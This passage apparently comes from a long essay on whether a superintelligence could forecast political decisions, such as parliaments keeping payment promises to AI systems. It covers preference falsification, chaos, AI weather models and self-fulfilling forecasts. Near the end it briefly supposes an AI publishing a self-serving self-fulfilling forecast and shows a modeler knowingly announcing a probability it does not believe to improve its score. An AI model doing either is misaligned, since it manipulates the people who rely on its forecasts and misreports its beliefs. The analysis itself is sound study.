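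In Kuran's model, x is a person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and S is the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have, with influential people counting for more. Supporting the opposition in public is worth F(S) + N(x), and supporting the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x). F and f are the social rewards of belonging to each side, which grow with its size, and N is the value of being true to oneself. If the social rewards are the same on both sides and all three functions rise in straight lines at the same rate, the person switches to the opposition when

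S > 1 − x.

Someone with a private preference of 0.9 would therefore speak out once they expected the opposition to have more than 10% of public support, a threshold like those in Granovetter's crowd. If everyone in a country had a private preference of 0.8, they would all want the government gone, but they would all support it in public as long as they expected the opposition to have no more than 20% of public support. The government would look secure until some small event made the opposition seem larger than that, and then its support could collapse within days.

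Kuran shows that well-informed people misjudged three revolutions. Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest base of support shortly before it led the revolution against him. Early in 1917 Lenin said in a talk in Switzerland that people his age would not live to see the great upheaval in Russia, which came within weeks. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest.

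These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because Kuran chose revolutions already known to have surprised people. A test would also have to include unpopular governments that survived and revolutions that people foresaw.

A superintelligence with access to people's private messages and conversations might well discover that they despised a government they praised in public. Kuran's model suggests that this would help show which apparently stable governments were at risk. Kuran also describes revolutionary leaders as unusually good at detecting such weakness, so at least some of it must be detectable.

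It is harder to discover what people would do if others moved first. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, argues that people who hid their opposition misled everyone, "including themselves", about whether an uprising could succeed. Someone who has never seen a large protest may not know how large one would have to be before they joined it. If so, their messages won't contain the answer, and a superintelligence would have to infer it from their character and past behaviour. The Czechoslovak government conducted opinion research that it told its pollsters not to show even to their friends, but this did not prevent the surprise of 1989, perhaps because people were as guarded with official pollsters as they were in public.

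Private data would therefore probably help more in estimating the risk of a revolution than in predicting its date. According to Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly. The wave of protests across the Arab world started after a Tunisian vegetable seller set himself on fire following a humiliating encounter with the police. Even a modeler that knew how Tunisians felt about their rulers would have had to foresee that encounter or a similar one to predict when the protests would begin.

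### Would complete information be enough?

Salganik and colleagues say that the limits they found hold "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". Their Music Lab experiment supports part of this claim unusually well because, unlike the Fragile Families Challenge, it provided several cases that were identical as far as anyone could tell from the songs and the population. The differences between the eight worlds are therefore irreducible error for a modeler that knows only the songs and the population.

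But each world had different visitors, arriving in a different order. The researchers never reran a world with the same people in the same order, so they couldn't check whether the result would repeat. It could have, as in Granovetter's crowd, where anyone with a complete list of thresholds can work out the exact number of rioters, even though a survey of average opinions isn't enough to predict the riot. As Yan and Rahal argued about individual lives, an error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of information. Random assignment can't show that a modeler who knew every visitor's tastes and the order of arrival would fail.

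Such a modeler would still need to predict the first few people's choices very accurately. If it wrongly predicts that the third visitor will skip a song, it will also be wrong about the download count that the fourth visitor sees. The mistake may fade where cascades correct themselves, as van de Rijt found in Music Lab. Elsewhere it may spread, and in chaotic systems small errors grow exponentially.

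Real politics may be easier to forecast than these experiments in one respect, because the first people to take a position are often party leaders rather than random strangers. Macy and colleagues mention that Richard Nixon markedly reversed opinion among ordinary Republicans when he introduced wage and price controls in 1971. A modeler could have predicted the reversal if it knew Nixon's plans, but not from surveys of Republican voters alone.

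A proposal to cancel a payment to an AI system might, like the 20 unfamiliar statements, have no settled party line. The first few politicians to speak could then determine which party defended the payment. A month before the vote, a modeler could probably identify those politicians and study their records. An AI system deciding 20 years earlier whether to accept the deal that promised the payment wouldn't know who they would be.

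## Chaos: how quickly small errors grow

When people copy each other, a forecaster's error about one early choice may fade or spread. In a chaotic system, small errors keep growing until the forecast is useless, and mathematicians can estimate how long that takes.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw this effect in 1961, as stadolf.eth (2026) recounts in *The Fourth Decimal Place That Broke the Forecast*. To extend a computer simulation of the weather, he typed in values from a printout, which had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run ended up completely different from the old one.

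### What makes a system chaotic

A system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. A very simple rule can do this. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop any whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816, which is still close. But the gap doubles at every step, and after eight steps the first sequence is at 0.8 and the second at 0.056.

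This rule contains no randomness, since the same starting number always gives the same sequence. Real systems usually receive random shocks, but *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) points out that chaos is well defined even with noise.

Chaos is also different from complexity. The doubling rule is chaotic but simple, while some very complicated systems resist disturbance. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) gives the example of the 40,000 neurons that control a heart, which can keep it working for a decade or more after a transplant.

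Chaos differs from ordinary ignorance. A modeler that hasn't read a treaty can read it, and a small misunderstanding of one clause usually stays small. In a chaotic system, even a modeler that knows the rules perfectly and the present state almost perfectly will see its forecast fail after a while, because the small error in the starting state grows.

### The horizon of a forecast

While an error is small, it grows roughly as

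δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt).

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, t is the time since then, δ(t) is the error at time t, and e is about 2.718. The growth rate λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent. The error doubles every 0.69/λ units of time if λ is positive, and shrinks if λ is negative.

Let Δ be the largest error the modeler can tolerate. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the horizon T at which the forecast stops being useful:

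T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a modeler's error about the balance of opinion in a parliament doubles every month and starts at a thousandth of the largest error the modeler can tolerate. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about ten months. If the modeler measured opinion a thousand times more accurately, it would last about 20. For a payment due in 30 years, the error would double 360 times, so the modeler would have to start with an error of about one part in 10^108 of that limit, which no conceivable survey or surveillance could achieve.

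The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the error doubled only every ten years, the original measurements would be good enough for a century. So someone who wants to rule out a 30-year forecast has to show both that the society is chaotic and that errors grow fast enough to spoil the forecast within 30 years.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-measured case of small errors growing quickly. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), forecast errors grow exponentially for the first five to eight days, then level off as they approach the size of the weather's normal variation.

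Meteorologists have long believed that they can't forecast the weather on a particular day much more than two weeks ahead. Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, quotes the climatologist Judah Cohen, who attributes this limit to Lorenz and says many climate researchers still consider it insurmountable. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, instead trace the limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

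Lorenz proposed a stricter limit than the horizon formula does. Under the formula, better measurements always extend the forecast, even if only slowly. But in the atmosphere, errors about small features grow faster than errors about large ones and spread to them, so each improvement in measurement can add less time than the last. Suppose halving the modeler's error adds four days to the forecast, halving it again adds two, the next halving adds one, and so on. Then even unlimited precision would add no more than eight days.

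Whether AI has broken the two-week limit depends on what counts as a forecast. AI models have improved forecasts within that limit. For example, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day of warning.

AI models have improved probability forecasts of the weather two to six weeks ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a competition, the AI Weather Quest, for forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Entrants divide the possible values of a week's average temperature, average air pressure or total rainfall into five ranges and give a probability for each, rather than predicting the weather on a particular day. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five models beat the long-run averages for the season at both three and four weeks in autumn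 2025, and that seven did the following winter.

*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner's method, which learns a weather model's typical errors from its past forecasts and corrects its new probabilities. In the autumn round, its rainfall forecasts improved on the long-run averages by 6% to 7% (a skill of 0.06 to 0.07), at least twice the improvement from a combination of six leading physics-based models. An improvement this small could help an energy company that makes many weather-dependent decisions, but not someone who needs to know whether it will rain on one particular day next month.

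Vonich and Hakim went further, but with hindsight. They adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast matched the known outcome as closely as possible. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases they fitted the forecast over 32 days, and it stayed useful for 27.5 days. The adjustments were typically no larger than the ordinary errors in weather records. The measurements therefore allowed for starting data that would have given a good month-long forecast, although nobody knows how to find such data before the month is over.

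Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers to forecast beyond 14 days, because the adjustments to the data had become too fine for the shorter format. The adjusted data reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62%, but reduced the error of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Some of the adjustments had presumably compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

Researchers still dispute whether the atmosphere itself is more predictable than Lorenz thought. Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly. But there is evidence that AI models leave out part of the problem. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models on the weather of late June 2021 and concluded that such models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

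In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because the data used to train these models leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. To test this, they trained neural networks on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at short intervals forecast the slow ones about seven times worse than a network trained on only the slow ones at longer intervals. The second network's Lyapunov exponent was about eight times smaller than the true system's. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables but not how errors in them multiply.

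This result bears on societies too, since a modeler might forecast a country better from a few slow variables, such as its age structure, debts and party loyalties, than from a simulation of every citizen. It is also a reason to distrust estimates of what is impossible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10^30 years of records, but today's AI weather models learn from about 40 years.

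### Heninger's argument about brains

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, have used chaos to argue that even a superintelligence couldn't predict some human behaviour. The argument that Heninger and Johnson (2023) make in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* can be put in five steps:

1. A superintelligence has to obey physics, so it can't measure anything with perfect precision. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty about atoms.
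2. In a chaotic system, this uncertainty grows until it affects things people care about. Extra precision delays this only slightly, as the horizon formula shows.
3. Neurons and networks of neurons can be chaotic.
4. In some circumstances, uncertainty may grow without interruption from the scale of atoms to the scale of what a person does.
5. If so, no modeler can predict that behaviour beyond a short horizon, however intelligent it is.

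The first two steps are well established. For the third, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects considerable evidence. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats every two flashes, above 12 it repeats every four, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In one network of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In human brains during epileptic seizures, they doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so measuring the brain a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only three to five seconds.

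Seizures are the clearest case of chaos in the brain. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis suggesting that chaos could help brains work with probabilities.

The fourth step is the weakest. The light-sensitive rods in a human eye respond to a single photon, but the retina doesn't seem to send a signal to the brain until about ten have arrived, so a disturbance of one photon may not reach the brain. AI Impacts knows of no evidence that molecules in the human brain amplify quantum effects the way some molecules in birds' eyes do. Heninger and Johnson admit that these questions are partly unsolved, but still think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable.

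### Errors that shrink and odds that last

A chaotic brain can still produce reliable behaviour. AI Impacts describes an experiment on rabbits in which the neurons that process smells fired chaotically until the rabbit smelled something it recognised. The neurons then settled into a regular pattern that was different for each smell. A judge's neurons may likewise be unpredictable from one second to the next, while the judge's view of a contract stays the same for years.

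Institutions correct errors too. If a clerk enters the wrong payment amount, an auditor may notice, and if a minister forgets a deadline, the other party's lawyers will send a reminder. For disturbances like these, λ is negative. Suppose officials correct half of any remaining discrepancy every month. After ten months, less than a thousandth of the original discrepancy is left, so the modeler never needed to know about it. A promise with a dedicated fund, a fixed date and a court to enforce it would therefore be easier to forecast than one that depends on the mood of each new parliament.

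This protection is weaker when opinion is close to a threshold. If a court is split five to four, a small change in one judge's thinking can reverse the decision, and no auditor will change it back.

Many statistics of a chaotic system are still predictable. Under the doubling rule, almost every starting number gives a sequence that is below 0.5 half the time, even though predicting its value after a thousand steps requires knowing the starting number to about 300 decimal places. Similarly, a meteorologist can't forecast the weather for a particular day next July but can still give sensible odds of rain.

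Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems but name two kinds of chaos in which it fails. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into several different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. A country that might become either a stable democracy or a military dictatorship would resemble the second kind. The frequencies of past events under one regime could mislead a modeler about the other.

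Even if the statistics are stable, they may not be enough for an AI system that has to decide whether to rely on a promise. Beyond the horizon, the best available forecast is the base rate, which may be too low when a broken promise would cost the system far more than a kept one would gain it. (It might also try to steer a chaotic society instead of predicting it.)

### Chaos in games

Even if each person were predictable, the interaction between people might not be. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who play the same game over and over. Each can choose among 50 moves, and the researchers drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Alice keeps a score Qᵢ for each move i and updates it after every round:

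Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α)Qᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ yⱼ(t).

Πᵢⱼ is Alice's payoff when she plays i and Bob plays j, yⱼ is the probability that Bob plays j, and α is the rate at which Alice forgets old results. She then plays move i with probability

xᵢ(t) = e^(βQᵢ(t)) / Σₖ e^(βQₖ(t)),

where β is how strongly she favours moves with high scores. Bob learns in the same way. The equations contain no random shocks, so everything that follows is determined by the payoffs and the starting scores.

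Play usually settled down when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was the other's loss. When they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, play often cycled or became chaotic. In the most irregular cases, a move could be very likely for a short time and then almost never occur for a long time. Experiments on how people learn suggest that real decisions may fall in or near the chaotic range, but most of them used games with only a few moves.

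In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied games with very many possible moves. They found that as the number of players grows, the range of learning habits for which play settles down shrinks to nothing. They suggest that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players. But the payoffs in these games are random, whereas people design many political rules, such as fixed terms and two-thirds majorities, partly to prevent constant upheaval.

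Chaos among individuals can also leave a collective average almost unchanged. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved this for a large population choosing between two options that get worse as more people choose them, such as two roads. If everyone learns at the same rate, the share x of people on the first road becomes

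x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

in the next round. Here b is the share at which both roads are equally slow, and a is the speed of learning. If people learn slowly, traffic can settle at b. If they learn fast, they overreact. With b at 0.6 and a at 10, a share of 50% is followed by 73%, 42%, 81% and 34%. When the two roads differ in how quickly they clog up, fast enough learning always leads to chaos. But Bielawski and colleagues proved that the average share over many rounds still converges to b. A modeler could forecast a year's average traffic almost exactly without being able to say which days would be bad. A promise that falls due on a single day depends on the state of the system on that day, so the reliable average would be little help.

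Real players don't necessarily behave chaotically. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013), groups of people played a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewarded thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups never settled on a fixed strategy, but their choices moved in stable cycles, which are much easier to forecast than chaos.

### Looking for chaos in social records

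A society is chaotic in the strict sense only if two nearly identical versions of it would move apart exponentially. Researchers can't rerun a country to test this, so they can only search the historical record for separate times when it was in nearly the same state and check how quickly the paths that followed diverged.

This takes an enormous amount of data. Suppose five quantities describe the state of a country's politics, and two moments count as similar if they fall in the same tenth of the range for all five. There are 100,000 possible combinations, but a century of monthly records has only 1,200 entries. With ten quantities, there are 10 billion combinations. Galla and Farmer likewise argue that when chaos in their games involves many dimensions, it can be effectively indistinguishable from noise, and no reasonable amount of past data would be enough to predict it.

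According to AI Impacts, some of the clearest evidence of chaos in groups of people comes from road traffic, where sensors record the flow continuously. Financial markets provide some evidence too, but AI Impacts is sceptical of it, partly because traders who found a predictable pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. Records of elections, laws and treaties are far too short to test for chaos. So nobody has established that politics is chaotic in the strict sense, or knows how long an error in a political forecast would take to double.

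A superintelligence might get further by working out a society's rules from knowledge of how people think, instead of inferring them from the historical record. It could then run simulations from slightly different starting points and measure λ. This would be the λ of its model, which could be too low, as it is in AI weather models, where errors grow more slowly than in the real atmosphere.

### Disturbances from outside politics

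Politics can be unpredictable without being chaotic, because unpredictable events outside politics can affect it. A storm can decide a close referendum by keeping some voters at home, and since nobody can forecast the storm months ahead, nobody can predict the result that early either, even with perfect knowledge of the voters. The pandemic that upset social scientists' forecasts in 2020 also began outside the trends they were studying.

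One person's death can matter as much. When Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, the decision about using the atomic bomb passed to Harry Truman, who had been vice-president for less than three months. A modeler forecasting in 1944 what the president would do with the bomb would have had to consider both men. Nobody can know whether Roosevelt would have decided differently, and AI Impacts notes that historians disagree about whether a single person can have a lasting effect on history.

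Over a long horizon, such changes are practically certain. If each of nine judges has a 3% chance of dying or retiring in any given year, the chance that all nine are still on the court after 20 years is 0.97^180, or about 0.4%. A modeler may know that governments tend to appoint judges who share their views, but to forecast how the court will rule on a promise, it would also have to forecast which governments will be in power when seats become vacant.

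## Reflexivity: forecasts that change what they forecast

A storm takes the same path whether or not anyone has forecast it. But people can read a forecast of what they will decide and change their plans, which can change the outcome. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. Patomäki recalls one of Merton's examples, a 1932 bank run, in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*. A sound bank can repay the depositors who want their money on an ordinary day, but not all its depositors at once. If enough of them believe that the bank will fail, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank does fail.

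A self-defeating forecast makes itself false. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes an example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never comes. Harel also gives a real case. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and other organisations responded with conservation work, and by 2017 the species no longer counted as endangered. But nobody knows whether the original forecast would have come true without the conservation work.

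*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that a forecast has no effect until someone treats it as credible and uses it. It may then change the record of events without changing the events themselves. If a program predicts a lot of crime in one district, the police send more patrols there and record more crimes, even if residents commit no more than before. The program then appears to have been right, so a good track record doesn't prove that a modeler understood the people it was forecasting.

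### A forecast that comes true after people react

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. If the forecaster corrects for that reaction, people react to the corrected forecast instead. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier stop, but Moriarty can expect that too, so Holmes should perhaps go to Dover after all.

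Two papers of 1954 showed that the forecaster can sometimes escape this regress. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about markets. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) what happens once people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

R(p) = p.

A forecast with this property is a fixed point.

Suppose a parliament is about to vote on whether to keep a promise, and p is the published probability that it will. The actual probability is

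y = 0.9 − 0.6p.

If the forecast is 0%, the promise's defenders campaign hard and parliament keeps it with probability 90%. If the forecast is 100%, they relax and the probability falls to 30%. If the probability falls linearly between these points, a forecast of p produces a probability of 0.9 − 0.6p. The two are equal when 1.6p = 0.9, so p = 0.5625. If the modeler announces 56.25%, the defenders campaign just hard enough to make the actual probability 56.25%.

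The modeler could also find the fixed point by trial and error. Suppose that without a forecast, people act as if the probability were 20%, which makes the actual probability 78%. If the modeler publishes 78%, the probability drops to 43%. Publishing 43% raises it to 64%, and publishing 64% lowers it to 52%. The distance from 56.25% shrinks by 40% each time. If the probability moved by more than the forecast did, each correction would overshoot by more than the last, but a modeler that knew how people react could still calculate the fixed point.

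A fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. The outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. The difference R(p) − p is therefore at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, and because it changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to several forecasts at once.

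To find the fixed point, the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In the example, suppose people act on the average of the published figure and their own figure of 20%. The reaction becomes y = 0.84 − 0.3p, and the correct forecast is about 65%. A forecaster that assumed people would fully believe the forecast would announce 56% and be wrong by 11 points. A superintelligence might judge how far people will believe a forecast much better, but it would have few records of how they react to forecasts from a superintelligence.

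The existence result also has limits within economics. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even a correct public forecast may be less informative than a secret one. In the parliament example, a secret forecast of 78% has an expected Brier score of 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.17. The published forecast of 56.25% has an expected score of 0.246, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Both forecasts are honest and calibrated, but publishing the forecast makes the vote harder to predict.

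### Reactions that jump

Now suppose the promise's defenders have an emergency fund. They spend it if the published probability is below 50%, and then they always win. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they keep the money and always lose. The reaction is

y = 1 if p < 0.5, and y = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

This reaction has no fixed point, so even a modeler who knows it perfectly has no correct forecast to publish. After any forecast below 50%, parliament is certain to keep the promise, and after any other forecast, it is certain to break it.

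School counsellors often follow a similar rule, giving extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold. Harel argues that jumps are common enough that the 1954 result doesn't apply in many cases. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only 11 values. Pollsters also publish rounded figures, so voters can't react to small differences. Shoppers may react much more to a rise from $39.99 to $40 than to other one-cent rises.

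How much this matters depends on the size of the jump. If the outcome jumps from above the forecast to below it, a forecast made at that point is wrong by no more than the size of the jump. One vote is 10 percentage points in a town of ten, but only 0.0001 points in an electorate of a million. If many people react at slightly different thresholds, their combined reaction is nearly smooth. Large jumps are more likely when a single rule or person decides, or when a crowd is on the edge of a cascade, like Granovetter's rioters.

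Harel also argues that some reactions to a forecast can't be predicted from any earlier data. For example, an engineer who hears that an asteroid will hit the Earth might invent a way to deflect it. This objection is weaker against a superintelligence, which might think of the invention before the engineer did. It would then only have to judge whether people would find it in time.

Grunberg and Modigliani accepted that a correct public forecast is impossible if people wait for it and then deliberately do something else. They thought such cases had little practical importance, but Harel disagrees. Companies under a price cap, for example, might cut production to discredit the official who forecast no shortage.

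### Random forecasts and calibration tests

A modeler can cope with jumps, in a limited sense, by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a modeler can efficiently learn to make random forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration tests, however people react. Researchers call a forecast performative if it helps to produce the outcome it describes.

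The proof depends on what counts as a test. Let x be what the modeler knows about a case, p its forecast and y the outcome. A test gives each case a weight c(x, p) between −1 and 1, and the modeler passes if the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

is close to zero. If every case has a weight of 1, the test checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. If promises by democracies have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0, it makes the same check for democracies.

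Perdomo starts with a game that looks harder than the real problem. In each round, the modeler announces a forecast, and an opponent who has seen it chooses the outcome, possibly just to make the forecast wrong. Mathematicians already had methods that pass the tests in the long run, even against this opponent.

One such method, K29, records its past errors. For each possible forecast in the new case, it adds up those errors, giving the most weight to similar cases with similar forecasts. A positive total means that outcomes have tended to be higher than forecasts, and a negative total means the opposite. K29 chooses a forecast for which the total is zero, so that past errors give no reason to move up or down. If there is no such forecast, it chooses 0 or 1. The opponent can still make the new forecast wrong, but can't make the new error add systematically to the old ones. The total error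 on each test therefore grows only as the square root of the number of rounds, and the average error shrinks towards zero.

Because the method works against an opponent who can choose any outcome, it also works with real people, even if their reaction jumps when the forecast changes slightly. The modeler plays n rounds with them and saves the forecasting rule from each round. For each later forecast, it picks one of the n saved rules at random.

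Perdomo also calculated how quickly the method learns. For k tests whose weights change continuously with the forecast, the average error on every test is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√(k/n) + 4√((ln k + ln(1/δ))/n).

With 100 tests, a million rounds and δ at 5%, the error bound is about 0.02, which is a useful guarantee. With 1,000 rounds it is 0.67, which guarantees almost nothing, although the actual error may be smaller. The guarantee also requires people to react to forecasts in the same way throughout. A bank that scores millions of loan applications might come close to these conditions, but a modeler forecasting whether parliaments keep promises to AI systems would not.

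Forecasts can also pass the tests without being informative. In the emergency fund example, the modeler could announce 49% half the time and 51% the other half. Parliament keeps the promise whenever the forecast is 49% and breaks it whenever the forecast is 51%. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50%, but every forecast is wrong by 51 points.

The average error on a test is then

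0.255 × [c(0.49) − c(0.51)].

If the test's weights change continuously with the forecast, the modeler can make the errors cancel almost completely by moving the two forecasts closer to 50%, because both then get nearly the same weight. But in a test that counts only forecasts below 50%, the average error is 0.255. The random forecasts pass only tests too coarse to distinguish 49% from 51%. Anyone who knew about the emergency fund could work out what parliament would do from the modeler's forecast without believing it.

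### Stable forecasts and the best forecast

Perdomo distinguishes two meanings of a good forecast. A forecast is stable if, once it is announced, no alternative under consideration fits the resulting outcomes better. It is optimal if the modeler could not have achieved a lower error by announcing one of the alternatives instead, with each forecast judged against the outcomes that its own announcement would produce.

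Forecasts can do well on statistical tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In Perdomo's example, the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A modeler that randomly announces either 50% or a slightly higher figure can come arbitrarily close to passing every continuous test. But the event then happens about half the time, and the mean squared error is about 0.25.

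If the modeler announces 0 instead, the event happens only 1% of the time and the mean squared error is 0.01. Announcing 1 gives the same error. These forecasts achieve the lowest error by influencing the outcome. People in this example do almost exactly what the modeler announces, so an extreme announcement leaves little uncertainty. Perdomo proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a forecast that passes suitable tests is stable, but this example shows that a stable forecast can also have the highest error of any available forecast.

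### How far false forecasts fulfil themselves

The Oak School experiment, which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson described in 1968, used false forecasts to test how strongly real people react to predictions. The researchers told teachers that a test had identified the children who would make remarkable intellectual gains over the next eight months, but they had actually picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other children's. Psychologists have argued ever since about how large such effects are.

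*Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up to the Music Lab experiment on song downloads, tested how false popularity figures affect people's choices. The researchers inverted the figures, so that the most downloaded songs appeared to be the least downloaded, and the reverse. They then let 12,207 people listen to the songs and download those they wanted. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

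The figures were false counts of past downloads, not forecasts, but visitors could use them in much the same way, to guess which songs they would like. An average song could apparently settle at either a popular or an unpopular fixed point, depending on the figure it started with. The best songs were appealing enough to attract people despite a low starting figure and recover from it.

Van de Rijt found similar self-correction in the original Music Lab worlds. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that this correction can happen when enough people resist the majority and choose what they think is best.

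People may also resist some false signals more than others. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues with more than 100,000 comments on a website. The researchers gave some new comments a false positive vote and others a false negative one. The false positive votes attracted more positive votes, while the false negative votes attracted more negative votes but also enough positive ones to cancel their effect.

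People lose little by choosing a bad song or website comment, so they have little reason to check what they see. A parliament deciding on a large payment has more reason to check, and opponents will point out mistakes. A false forecast would probably have the most influence on a promise that few people had a settled opinion about.

### When several forecasts would come true

Harel argues that self-fulfilling forecasts can only help a forecaster. This is true of accuracy, but it doesn't settle which forecast the forecaster should publish when any of several would come true if published.

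Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers trying to avoid traffic jams are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Among trackers, a published forecast can make itself true if everyone believes it, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome without publishing a forecast.

Suppose voters will support paying an AI system only if they expect other voters to support it. If the published chance of payment is 35% or less, the actual chance is 5%. If the published chance is 60% or more, the actual chance is 80%. Between those points, the actual chance rises in a straight line:

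y = 3p − 1.

There are now three fixed points, at 5%, 50% and 80%. The middle one is unstable. If the modeler announces 51%, the actual chance becomes 53%. Announcing 53% makes it 59%, announcing 59% makes it 77%, and announcing 77% makes it 80%. But a small error in announcing 5% or 80% doesn't change the actual chance.

Each of the three forecasts is correct if the modeler publishes it, so more data about the voters would not identify a single correct one. By choosing which one to publish, the modeler also chooses how likely the payment is. An AI system that wanted the money would have a reason to announce 80%, and that forecast would be correct.

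A modeler that cared only about accuracy would instead announce a 5% chance that the voters will agree to pay, and they would refuse. Its expected Brier score would be 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, compared with 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16, if it announced 80%. The score is lower at 5% because the outcome is more certain, regardless of whether the outcome is good.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem more generally. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score is proper as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. When the forecast does affect the event, the one with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, so the forecaster gains by announcing a probability it doesn't believe.

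The parliament example shows why. If the modeler announces p and the actual probability is y, its expected Brier score is

y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p².

With y = 0.9 − 0.6p, the expected score becomes 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p², which is lowest when p is about 0.545. The actual probability is then 57.3%, so the modeler knowingly announces a figure almost 3 points too low. Its score is slightly better than at the honest fixed point (0.2455 instead of 0.2461) because the announcement also changes how uncertain the vote is.

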